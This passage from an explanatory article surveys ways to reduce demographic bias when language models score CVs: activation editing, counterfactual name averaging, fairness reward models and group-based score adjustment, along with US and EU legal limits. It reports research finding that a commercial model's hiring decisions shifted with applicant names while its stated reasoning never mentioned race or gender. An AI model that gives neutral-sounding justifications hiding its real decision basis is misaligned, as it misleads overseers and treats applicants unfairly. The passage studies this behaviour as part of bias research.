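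Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5, and the group averages were (5, 4) and (2, 2). The difference between the averages is (3, 2), which whitening turns into (3, 4), so u is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages lie at 6.2 and 2.8 along u, and their midpoint is 4.5. A token with activations (6, 4) lies at 6.8, so the edit moves it back by 2.3 to the midpoint, which changes its activations to (4.62, 2.16).

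The groups still differ after the edit. In this example, it moves the group averages to (3.98, 2.64) and (3.02, 3.36), which match along u but are still a third as far apart as before. The whitened direction doesn't run exactly through both averages, so the edit removes only part of the difference. A model may also encode race in ways that no single direction captures.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from the short synthetic scenarios of Tamkin and colleagues, then applied the edit at every layer and token while the models processed real CVs. Across four open-weight models, the edit reduced the gaps to typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked in the college test, although the directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is its main advantage over deleting or swapping names, which leaves the college unchanged.

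| Model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | Interview rate, simple prompt | Interview rate, realistic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

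The edit reduced capability negligibly in two models and noticeably in Gemma-3 12B, which lost 3.7 points on MMLU. A cruder edit, which sets the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

Before the edit, the models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants for interviews, so few were close enough to the boundary for a name to change the answer. This may partly explain why the gaps had seemed to vanish with simple prompts. A graded score might have revealed an effect too small to change a yes-or-no answer.

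The last column shows a risk for anyone with a fixed pass mark, because Gemma-3 12B's interview rate rose by 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute the rise mainly to correcting bias, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. Closing a 12-point gap between two equally large groups moves the average by at most 6 points if the new rate lies between the old ones. A gender gap of the same size could account for another 6.

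Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave the same model pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and its decisions showed no racial gap. Yet the difference between its activations for Black-sounding and White-sounding names grew from layer to layer. Pushing the middle layers' activations towards one group by a multiple of this difference could reverse nearly all decisions, but pushing them towards the other group had little effect. This asymmetry might contribute, because moving both groups to the midpoint can change the average decision if the model reacts more strongly to one direction. The comparison is loose, however, because these pushes were 5 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, while affine editing moves each group by about half of it.

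An edit can also appear to reduce bias by making the model less useful. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) examined edits to activations on BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotypes. One edit improved a standard bias score in all eleven categories, but it also made the model answer fewer questions in each. Among the questions it did answer, bias fell in only eight categories, and the average improvement was a seventh as large. A CV scorer that must return a number can't decline to answer, but an edit could make it give every CV the same score. Anyone who edits activations should therefore check that good CVs still score higher than mediocre ones.

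Karvonen and Marks tested their edit only on yes-or-no outputs. No one seems to have published a test of it on graded scores, or a 2026 replication. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely applied such tools to demographic bias systematically and across varied tasks.

Nothing in the method depends on the form of the output, though. It changes the activations before the model computes any logits, so it can affect score tokens as easily as "yes" and "no". For a regression head, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. If the head computes w · h + b, an edit to its input h changes the score by

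−(h · u − m)(w · u)

This cancels the difference in score that comes from different positions along u. If most of a name's effect lies along that direction, most of the gap disappears. It is still an open question whether this happens for CV scores, but researchers could find out with little effort by rerunning the same experiment with a ten-point scale.

### Scoring the CV under both names

Editing activations requires access to the model's weights. An employer who uses a commercial service can instead score each CV under both names and take the average:

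ŝ(x) = ½ (s(x, A) + s(x, B))

This method, called counterfactual averaging, gives 6.925 for either name in the running example, the same as averaging the two token distributions. But it needs only the scores, so it also works with regression heads and with models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

Averaging doesn't shrink the score differences that reflect quality along with the gap between names, as a higher temperature does. If name B changes the logits of the stronger CV, C, by the same amounts as those of the first CV, C scores 7.55 under name A and 7.28 under name B, an average of 7.41. Its average is 0.49 higher than the first CV's, compared with a lead of 0.45 when both have name A.

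The average can still fall on the wrong side of a pass mark. With a pass mark of 7, the CV passed under name A before averaging and now fails under both names. The method does not show that the CV deserves a 6.925, or that the two versions should count equally.

In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite a text for each value of an attribute, such as gender, and then take a weighted average of the main model's predictions for the rewritten versions. They study how to choose the weights and prove that an average with any fixed weights, including equal ones, ranks cases in the same order as the best predictor that ignores the attribute. The proof assumes, among other things, that the attribute shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount.

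The averaged probabilities can still be too high or too low. To correct this, engineers should weight each version of the text by how often its attribute value occurred alongside similar content in the training data. Under further assumptions, they can estimate these weights from the probability the model assigns to each version. If the model in the running example assigned the version with name A three times the probability of the other version, the weighted average would be 0.75 × 7.10 + 0.25 × 6.75 = 7.01. Both names would again get the same score, but this time both would pass.

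Matton and colleagues tested their methods on two text-classification benchmarks and six language models. A version that chooses between equal and estimated weights outperformed other inference-time corrections and often came close to fine-tuning on balanced data. The predictions had only two labels, so the guarantee about ranking doesn't automatically extend to a ten-point scale.

### What averaging leaves behind

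Averaging removes only the effect of whatever the software swaps. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) applied it to simple statistical models that predict income, reoffending and credit risk from tables. For income, the difference between men and women in the rate of favourable predictions fell from 18.7 to 11.6 points with logistic regression, but only from 19.3 to 18.4 with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Averaging doesn't change other features in the tables that are correlated with gender, such as education and marital status. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points.

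Arévalo and Oliva also present a theorem that the gap in error rates after averaging is at most half the model's average counterfactual gap. The model that takes a point off for the evening college shows that this can't be true in general. Its counterfactual gap is zero, so the theorem implies equal error rates, yet everyone in group B gets a score one point too low.

The original definition of counterfactual fairness, from *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017), calls a decision fair if it would be the same had the person belonged to a different group. This is more demanding than a name swap, because an applicant who had belonged to a different group might also have gone to a different college.

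If the software averages over each applicant's own name and one counterpart, two people from the same group with different names can still get different scores. The employer can avoid this by replacing every applicant's name with the same fixed set of names and averaging over the set. The applicant's real name then has no influence, as with redaction, but the model still sees a normal CV. That can be an advantage, because GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests when Hoffstedde and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder.

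The number of runs grows with the number of groups. For example, covering the twelve combinations of sex and race in the triage study by Lee and colleagues would require twelve runs per patient. Using several names for each combination would multiply that number.

An employer also has to swap the names before the first model reads the CV. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024), one model summarised CVs and another scored the summaries from 1 to 10, with a 9 or 10 leading to an interview. When the summariser knew the names, interview rates differed by 5.2 percentage points between the groups interviewed most and least often. When only the scoring model saw the names, the gap was 2 points. Swapping names only at the scoring step would miss any bias already in the summaries, so the employer has to run both models on each version of the CV.

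Some attributes are hard to swap. An essay in a second-language writer's style has no name to replace, so a model would have to rewrite the whole text, which might also change its quality. Other swaps produce nonsense, such as a man with complications in pregnancy. When group membership should affect the score, as when doctors interpret creatinine levels, averaging the scores combines a correct assessment with an incorrect one.

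*Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (2026) combines predictions inside a model that works with both images and text, rather than averaging the model's final outputs. Combining them at a particular layer reduced the overall bias measure to 7.9%, compared with 11.1% at the final layer. Stronger counterfactual changes helped only up to a point, after which the model began to lean towards the group they had introduced.

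### Giving fairer reasoning more weight

When a model reasons before it answers, its reasoning is another place to look for bias. Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, sample 32 chains of reasoning for each case. A small model, the Fairness Reward Model, rates every step of each chain between 0 and 1, and the average over the steps is the chain's fairness score r(k). The method then gives each chain a weight:

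w(k) = exp(r(k) / τ) / Σ exp(r(j) / τ)

The final decision is the answer with the highest total weight. A low τ gives the fairest chains most of the influence, and a high τ makes the result close to an ordinary majority vote.

In one example, two chains assessed whether the same defendant would reoffend. One treated race as neutral and got a fairness score of 0.931, while the other cited the defendant's race as a risk factor and got 0.699. With τ = 0.2, the setting in most of the experiments, the neutral chain gets 3.2 times as much weight.

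To train the reward model, Hall and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label 255,000 reasoning steps as biased or unbiased. On a sample of 100, its labels matched human labels 75% of the time, compared with 88% agreement between people. The trained reward model reduced the gap in false positives between Black and White defendants by 25% to 75% without reducing accuracy. It also narrowed gaps in content moderation and in predicting people's occupations from their biographies, two tasks it had not been trained on.

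For a numeric score, an engineer could replace the vote with a weighted mean of the scores from the different chains. Hall and colleagues tested only categories, but the arithmetic is easy to change. It is harder to determine whether biased reasoning can be recognized from the text of a chain.

Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning of commercial models in settings with significant gaps between groups, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no case in which the justification mentioned race or gender. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which in one setting invited Black and female applicants at rates 10 to 11 percentage points higher. Its decision changed with the demographic signal for 63 CVs, and its reasoning never mentioned that signal.

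One CV described about twenty years of IT work, mostly for the government and the military. When the CV carried the name Tamika Williams, the model judged the experience transferable and recommended an interview despite the CV's presentation. It rejected the application when the name was Todd Baker, citing the dated presentation and the lack of experience at modern technology companies. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who hadn't read the other.

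A fairness model that reads one chain at a time has nothing to penalise here. If it gives every chain 0.9, all the weights are equal and the 0.35 gap in the running example remains. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that their model is less likely to detect bias that is visible only in statistical patterns. Their main experiments used a small Llama model that often wrote openly about race when the prompt mentioned it. The method is therefore most useful when a model's prejudices appear in its written reasoning, which was not the case for the commercial models that Karvonen and Marks tested.

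The reward model can also score reasoning wrongly when it mentions race openly. One chain included a racial generalisation but based its decision on other factors, while another used race in its final assessment, yet their fairness scores were nearly the same, at 0.744 and 0.745. The reward model rates each step without accounting for how much that step contributed to the decision.

### Which premises survive

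Counterfactual averaging provably closes the gap between names for any kind of numeric output, without retraining, so methods applied during or after generation can work on scores. The evidence for affine editing comes from experiments with yes-or-no answers, but the edit also reduced bias from a proxy, which averaging over names can't do.

A score of 6 can still be called biased only in comparison with another score, which helps explain the results. Averaging compares two versions of a CV, and affine editing starts from a comparison of two groups. The Fairness Reward Model makes no such comparison and misses biased reasoning that sounds neutral. Some biased text can also be recognized only by comparison. For example, the rejection of Todd Baker looks unfair only next to the acceptance of Tamika Williams.

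The objections to adding variety and to blocking scores don't apply to averaging or editing, because neither method deliberately makes scores more random and both leave every number on the scale available.

The premise about rewriters holds more narrowly, for an employer who has only a file of finished scores. Averaging needs the CV and another run of the model, and editing needs the model's activations, so this employer can use neither method.

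## Adjusting finished scores by group

An employer who has only applicants' finished scores and group labels can still adjust the scores to reduce bias. This is the most direct objection to the argument that bias in scores must be reduced earlier. Researchers worked out how to make such adjustments to credit scores, crime forecasts and student grades before employers had language models to score CVs, and called the method post-processing, in the older of the term's two senses.

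### What counts as a fair result

An adjustment needs a target, and two are common. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to pass:

P(pass | A) = P(pass | B)

For scores, researchers often use a stricter version that requires both groups to have the same distribution of scores, so their pass rates are equal at every possible pass mark.

Equal opportunity compares only the people who deserve to pass:

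P(pass | A, qualified) = P(pass | B, qualified)

Here "qualified" refers to a real outcome, such as repaying a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed this definition because they saw two faults in demographic parity. A company can satisfy parity by choosing the best applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other, as long as the percentages match. And if the groups' real outcomes differ, parity rules out even a perfect prediction. Hardt and colleagues also defined a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which also requires unqualified people to have the same chance of passing in both groups.

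The evening-college example shows that the two definitions can conflict. Half of group A deserve a 6 and half deserve an 8. Everyone in group B deserves an 8, but the model scores them all one point too low. With a pass mark of 8, half of group A pass and nobody in group B does. If the employer lowers the pass mark to 7 for group B only, everyone who deserves an 8 passes and nobody else does. That satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity, because 50% of group A and 100% of group B pass.

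### A separate cut-off for each group

For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues recommend giving each group its own cut-off score, so that qualified people pass at the same rate in every group. An engineer uses past cases with scores, groups and real outcomes to find the cut-offs that produce any given pass rate, then chooses the rate at which mistakes do the least harm. After that, each decision requires only the person's score and group. Equalised odds usually requires two cut-offs per group, with a lottery for people who score between them.

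Hardt and colleagues compared several rules for setting cut-offs, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They counted a person as defaulting if the person left a debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a loan is worthwhile to the lender if the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, then calculated the most profitable cut-offs for Asian, Black, Hispanic and White applicants under each rule.

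| Rule | How it sets the cut-offs | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Separately for each group, with no fairness requirement | 100% |
| Race-blind | One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The same share of non-defaulters qualifies in each group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | The same shares of non-defaulters and of defaulters qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The same share of all applicants qualifies | 69.8% |

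The race-blind cut-off cost the lender almost nothing, but Black people who would have repaid were much less likely to qualify than others who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removed it at a cost of about 7% of the profit. Hardt and colleagues consider it a merit that the lender bears this cost, because the lender can reduce it by improving its predictions for the groups it currently predicts badly.

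Even so, the inventors of this well-known method for adjusting finished scores advise companies to invest in better data first and to adjust scores only when that is no longer possible. Their reason is that better data makes any prediction more accurate, which applies whether or not the output is a number.

For CV scores, the main obstacle is missing outcome data. An employer knows how the people it hired performed but almost nothing about the ones it rejected, so it can't easily tell which past applicants were qualified. Much of the work on adjusting whole ranges of scores uses demographic parity because it doesn't require outcome data.

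### Moving the groups to a common distribution

A cut-off produces only a yes or a no. An employer who wants to rank applicants needs new scores, and Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, derived the most accurate way to compute scores that satisfy demographic parity. Their method, quantile mapping, has three steps:

1. Find u, the share of the applicant's own group with the same score or a lower one.
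2. In every group k, look up Q(k, u), the score of the person at that same position.
3. Average these scores, weighting each group by its share p(k) of all applicants:

   new score = Σ p(k) × Q(k, u)

Suppose that groups A and B are equally large, and that group A's scores are spread evenly from 5 to 9 and group B's from 4 to 8. The middle member of group A has a 7 and the middle member of group B has a 6. Both are at u = 0.5, so both get an adjusted score of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.5. If group A made up three quarters of the applicants, both would get 6.75.

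The last two columns of the table show what happens if group B's scores are more spread out and range from 2 to 10.

| Position in the group | Group A | Group B | New score for both | Group B, wider range | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Middle | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Highest | 9 | 8 | 8.5 | 10 | 9.5 |

With the wider range, the best applicant in group B loses half a point, even though group B has the lower average. Quantile mapping is therefore not the same as adding a bonus to one group's scores.

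Moving both groups' scores toward each other changes the scores less than moving only one group's. Suppose groups A and B are the same size and their scores are distributed the same way, except that B's are one point lower. Lowering A's scores and raising B's by half a point makes the groups equal, with an average squared change of 0.25. Raising only B's scores by a full point also makes them equal, but the average squared change is 0.5. Chzhen and colleagues proved that if the original scores are the best possible predictions, adjusting both groups this way gives the smallest average squared error of any scores with the same distribution in both groups.

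An engineer can set up the mapping using past scores and group labels, without true scores. For any scoring model, the largest difference between the two groups' pass rates at any pass mark after the mapping has an expected value of at most 6 / √(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases in the smaller group. That limit is 0.19 for 1,000 cases and 0.06 for 10,000, but the actual difference can be much smaller.

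Chzhen and colleagues tested quantile mapping on five datasets, including one with the grades of 20,649 American law students, where they compared predictions for white and non-white students. With a random forest, the largest difference between the two groups' shares below any given score fell from 0.11 to 0.02, while the mean squared error rose from 0.046 to 0.064. A competing method that imposes fairness during training reached a difference of 0.04 with an error of 0.050. Across all five datasets, quantile mapping had about 53% less unfairness than this competitor but about 12% more error. The researchers measured error against recorded grades, so if those grades are biased, some of the added error may come from correcting that bias.

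### Ties, partial adjustments and several scores at once

The formula assumes that scores vary continuously. This is mostly not a problem for credit scores, but a language model that rates CVs from 1 to 10 gives many applicants the same score. Chzhen and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random amount to every score before looking up its position.

Suppose that 60% of group A get a 7 and 40% an 8, while 80% of group B get a 7 and 20% an 8. After the mapping, 60% of each group have a 7, 20% have a 7.5 and 20% have an 8. To get there, a randomly chosen half of the group A applicants with an 8 drop to 7.5, and a randomly chosen quarter of the group B applicants with a 7 rise to 7.5. An employer can avoid most of this randomness by adjusting the probability-weighted mean, which rarely produces exact ties, but this requires access to the model's token probabilities.

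An employer can also remove only part of the gap. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes adjustments with a tolerance α, the fraction of the original unfairness that may remain. The paper measures unfairness by squared distances between distributions, so α = 0.25 would leave half of the original gap in the first example. The middle member of group A would move from 7 to 6.75, and the middle member of group B from 6 to 6.25.

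Li and colleagues warn against adjusting several scores one at a time. They imagine a college that admits students whose predicted chance of accepting an offer is above 0.45 and whose predicted chance of finishing the degree is above 0.6. Each prediction has the same distribution in both groups, yet only students from one group exceed both cut-offs, because the two predictions are correlated differently in the two groups. An employer whose model rates skills and experience separately could have the same problem. Li and colleagues' method adjusts all the scores together.

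### Whether acting late has to cost accuracy

Fukuchi (2025) proved in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* that, under certain conditions, correcting a model's predictions after training works essentially as well as any other method, including training the model to be fair. The proof concerns minimax optimality, which means that no other method has a smaller worst-case error across a given range of situations.

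Fukuchi considers all methods that come to satisfy demographic parity as their data grows. In simplified form, the smallest worst-case error that any of them can achieve with n examples lies between two limits:

E(n) ≤ E_fair(n) ≤ C × (L² × E(n) + M(n))

E(n) is the smallest worst-case error of ordinary prediction, without any fairness requirement. M(n) is the error in estimating the map from old scores to new ones, and C and L are constants. An engineer can achieve the upper limit in two steps, by training an ordinary predictor on half of the data and then using the other half to estimate the map.

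Predicting an outcome from complex input such as text is usually much harder than learning to turn one number into another, so E(n) usually shrinks more slowly than M(n) as the data grows and dominates both limits. When it does, the two-step procedure improves with more data as fast as any fair method can, including methods that build fairness into training. Hardt and colleagues had proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions: the best decision rule that satisfies equal opportunity depends only on the best possible score and the person's group.

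Fukuchi's theorem makes several assumptions:

- The ordinary predictor is itself minimax optimal.
- Each person's group is known.
- Scores vary continuously, and the map never stretches or compresses differences between them by more than the factor L.
- Nothing is known in advance about how inputs relate to outcomes or how the groups differ.

A chatbot that rates CVs with whole numbers violates the assumption that scores are continuous, and nobody has shown that its ratings are optimal predictions of any outcome. The constant C also allows for a training method that is more accurate by a fixed factor. The theorem measures error as the distance from the best predictor that satisfies parity, so it leaves out any accuracy lost by requiring parity. It still disproves the general claim that correcting finished scores must be worse than intervening earlier.

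### Language models, and people whose group is unknown

Group cut-offs and quantile mapping both require knowing each person's group when the decision is made, and many employers don't have that information. Some newer methods need group labels only during setup. Researchers have tested two of these on language models, but the outputs were categories rather than graded scores.

In *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions*, Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues (2024) had PaLM 2 S, a Google model, decide whether online comments were toxic. They read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", so each decision started as a number. They also built a second classifier by training a simple statistical model on PaLM's internal representations of the comments. Because being flagged is the bad outcome, they applied equal opportunity to harmless comments, which should be equally likely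 to be wrongly flagged whichever group they mention.

The table shows the rate of false alarms for comments about two religious groups, divided by the rate for comments about Christians. A fair classifier would have a ratio of 1.

| Classifier | Muslim | Jewish |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 S with a prompt | 1.89 | 1.48 |
| Trained on PaLM's internal representations | 2.24 | 1.71 |

The researchers then compared three remedies. The first was a sentence in the prompt asking the model to be as fair as possible, either in general, towards religious groups, or towards the particular group. The second was an in-training penalty on the difference between groups in the scores of harmless comments. The third, which they call post-processing, trains a small correction model and multiplies its probabilities with the original ones:

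p̃(y) ∝ p(y) × c(y)

Here y is "Yes" or "No", and c(y) is the correction model's probability for that answer. Training rewards the correction model for making false alarms equally common across groups and for staying close to the original predictions.

The prompts did worst, either leaving the ratios high or lowering them but reducing accuracy. False alarms for both groups remained about 40% more common than for Christians. For the classifier trained on internal representations, the in-training penalty generally gave the best combination of fairness and accuracy, ahead of post-processing. The penalty couldn't be used on the prompted model because prompting involves no training, and users often can't train a commercial model. For the prompted model, post-processing improved fairness without much loss of accuracy.

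Atwood and colleagues also trained a correction on the outputs of PaLM 2 S and applied it to the larger PaLM 2 L. It made the larger model's decisions fairer, but reduced accuracy more than it had on PaLM 2 S. They tested only one family of models, one dataset and a few simple prompts, so better prompts might have done more.

This correction happens after scoring, but the correction model receives a numerical representation of the comment as well as its score, so it can adjust the same score differently for two comments.

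Many commercial models don't reveal their internal representations. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao worked around this by asking the model about the person's group as well as about the outcome. One of their tasks was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, with race as the protected characteristic. The method has four steps:

1. Ask the model whether the person earns more than $50,000, and read off the probabilities of the answers.
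2. Ask which race the person is, first supposing that the income is above $50,000 and then supposing that it isn't.
3. Multiply these probabilities to get one for every combination of race and income, and correct them using examples with known answers.
4. Train a small fair classifier that takes only these probabilities as input.

With five racial categories and two income levels, the classifier receives only ten numbers per person. In theory, these could be enough, because the best fair decision depends only on the probabilities of the outcome and of group membership. But a language model's estimates of these probabilities are imperfect, so some useful information is lost.

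The researchers tried three fairness algorithms with GPT-4o and three open-weight models. They used two datasets on income and one each on reoffending, toxic comments, and guessing which of 28 occupations a biography describes. The method generally gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than leaving the bias uncorrected. It also beat fairness algorithms that used the open-weight models' internal representations, even though the representations contain more information. But Llama 3.1 8B's representation has 4,096 numbers, and one of the income datasets supplied only 2,000 training examples, too few to learn which of those numbers matter. As that training set grew, algorithms trained on the original table columns became the most effective, until those trained on internal representations overtook them.

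Leaving out the questions about group membership made the results worse in most settings. The exceptions were in the reoffending data and the biographies. On the reoffending data, the language models guessed race poorly (about 66% balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%), so the guesses added little. For the biographies, the probabilities of the 28 occupations already revealed a person's sex with 88% balanced accuracy, so asking about it was hardly necessary.

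An employer could extend this method to CV scores by asking the model for the probability of each score and of each group. But the method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. As substitutes, Xian and colleagues mention sampling many answers or asking the model to state its confidence.

Someone who has the model's weights can adjust its scores without knowing or guessing a person's group at the moment of decision. In *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD*, Zuo, Zhu and Khalili (2025) change the weights of one layer in a trained network so that its outputs have nearly the same averages and spread for both groups. If the layer's inputs follow a normal distribution in each group, equalising these two properties exactly makes the final score independent of the group. They report a trade-off between fairness and accuracy that is similar to or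 better than that of other methods. They call their method post-processing, but it resembles Karvonen and Marks's edits to internal representations and would count as intra-processing under the definitions of Gallegos and colleagues.

All three approaches still require group labels for a sample of past cases. They also base each correction on the group a person's data resembles, which may not be the person's actual group. For example, a woman whose CV reads like most men's CVs might get the correction meant for men.

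### Real differences and hidden errors

Even with perfect group labels, enforcing demographic parity can make correct scores wrong. Suppose the model in the evening-college example gave everyone the score they deserve. Quantile mapping would then give half of each group a 7 and the other half an 8. The weaker half of group A would rise from 6 to 7, and half of group B would drop from 8 to 7. Since everyone in group B is tied, the software would choose at random whose scores to lower.

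Defenders of parity can reply that it makes sense when we have good reason to think the groups are equally able, or when discrimination produced the recorded outcomes. Equal opportunity avoids the problem where trustworthy outcomes exist, and a partial adjustment limits the harm where the evidence is mixed. It is hard to know which case applies.

It isn't always possible to tell from scores and outcomes whether a score uses group membership as a shortcut. Hardt and colleagues showed this with two imaginary credit scores. One predicts repayment from a person's group, or from a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. The other uses only wealth, which in this scenario determines repayment and happens to differ between the groups. The researchers chose the numbers so that scores, outcomes and groups are related in exactly the same way in both cases, so no test based on those three things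 can tell the shortcut from the legitimate score. Someone has to find out what the score is based on. The researchers who found lower scores for some TOEFL writers faced much the same problem.

Errors within a group are harder to correct. An adjustment based only on the score and the group can't separate people who deserve their score from those who deserve more, as with the English learners who all got a 3. Quantile mapping also preserves the order within each group, so if the model ranks someone who went to the evening college below a weaker member of the same group, the adjusted scores will too. A correction model that reads the CV could in principle fix such errors, as could editing the model's activations or redacting the college's name.

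A related error occurs when the bias follows a signal that only partly matches the group. In the running example, the CV gets 7.10 under name A and 6.75 under name B. If the groups are equally large and otherwise alike, and name B lowers every score by 0.35, quantile mapping moves both scores to 6.925, the same result as counterfactual averaging, without another run of the model. But a member of group B whose name suggests group A was not penalized. Quantile mapping would still raise that person's score from 7.10 to about 7.28, higher than anyone else's with the same CV. Counterfactual averaging would give all of them 6.925.

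### Legal limits in the United States and the EU

In American hiring, the law is a bigger obstacle to adjusting scores by group than the mathematics. US employment offices once used the General Aptitude Test Battery to refer job seekers to employers, and converted results into percentiles within each racial or ethnic group, which is the first step of quantile mapping. A National Academies committee recommended that score adjustments, possibly of this kind, continue to play a role.

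In the United States, section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions. Group cut-offs and quantile mapping fit this description almost exactly. A language model's rating of a CV may or may not count as such a test, but an employer would take a serious legal risk by assuming that it doesn't. Adjusting a score according to an applicant's guessed race may be no safer than using their recorded race.

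Employers can also face legal trouble for leaving a gap alone. US federal guidelines on employee selection (in the eCFR) treat a selection procedure that has an adverse impact on a race, sex or ethnic group as discriminatory unless the employer can justify it. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it can't repeal the 1991 Act, which also covers adverse impact. An employer who finds a gap therefore has good reason to change how the model scores everyone, for instance by redacting names or averaging scores over a fixed set of names, instead of changing one group's results. This is a strong argument for acting before the score is final, but it comes from employment law and would apply equally to a human examiner's marks. The 1991 ban doesn't cover school essays or emergency triage, where other rules apply.

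EU law restricts the use of data needed to adjust scores by group. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data about ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover data about sex or age. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for high-risk systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, marking students' work and prioritising emergency patients. Providers may process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

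These conditions suit methods such as the correction model of Atwood and colleagues, which uses group labels once, on a sample of past cases. They fit badly with quantile mapping, which needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use. The 2024 exception is also for providers, the companies that develop a system, but an employer who only uses one is usually a deployer. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category, so anyone relying on it should check the current wording. The EU's separate laws on equal treatment, not the permission to process data, determine whether an employer may give different final scores to two applicants with the same original score.
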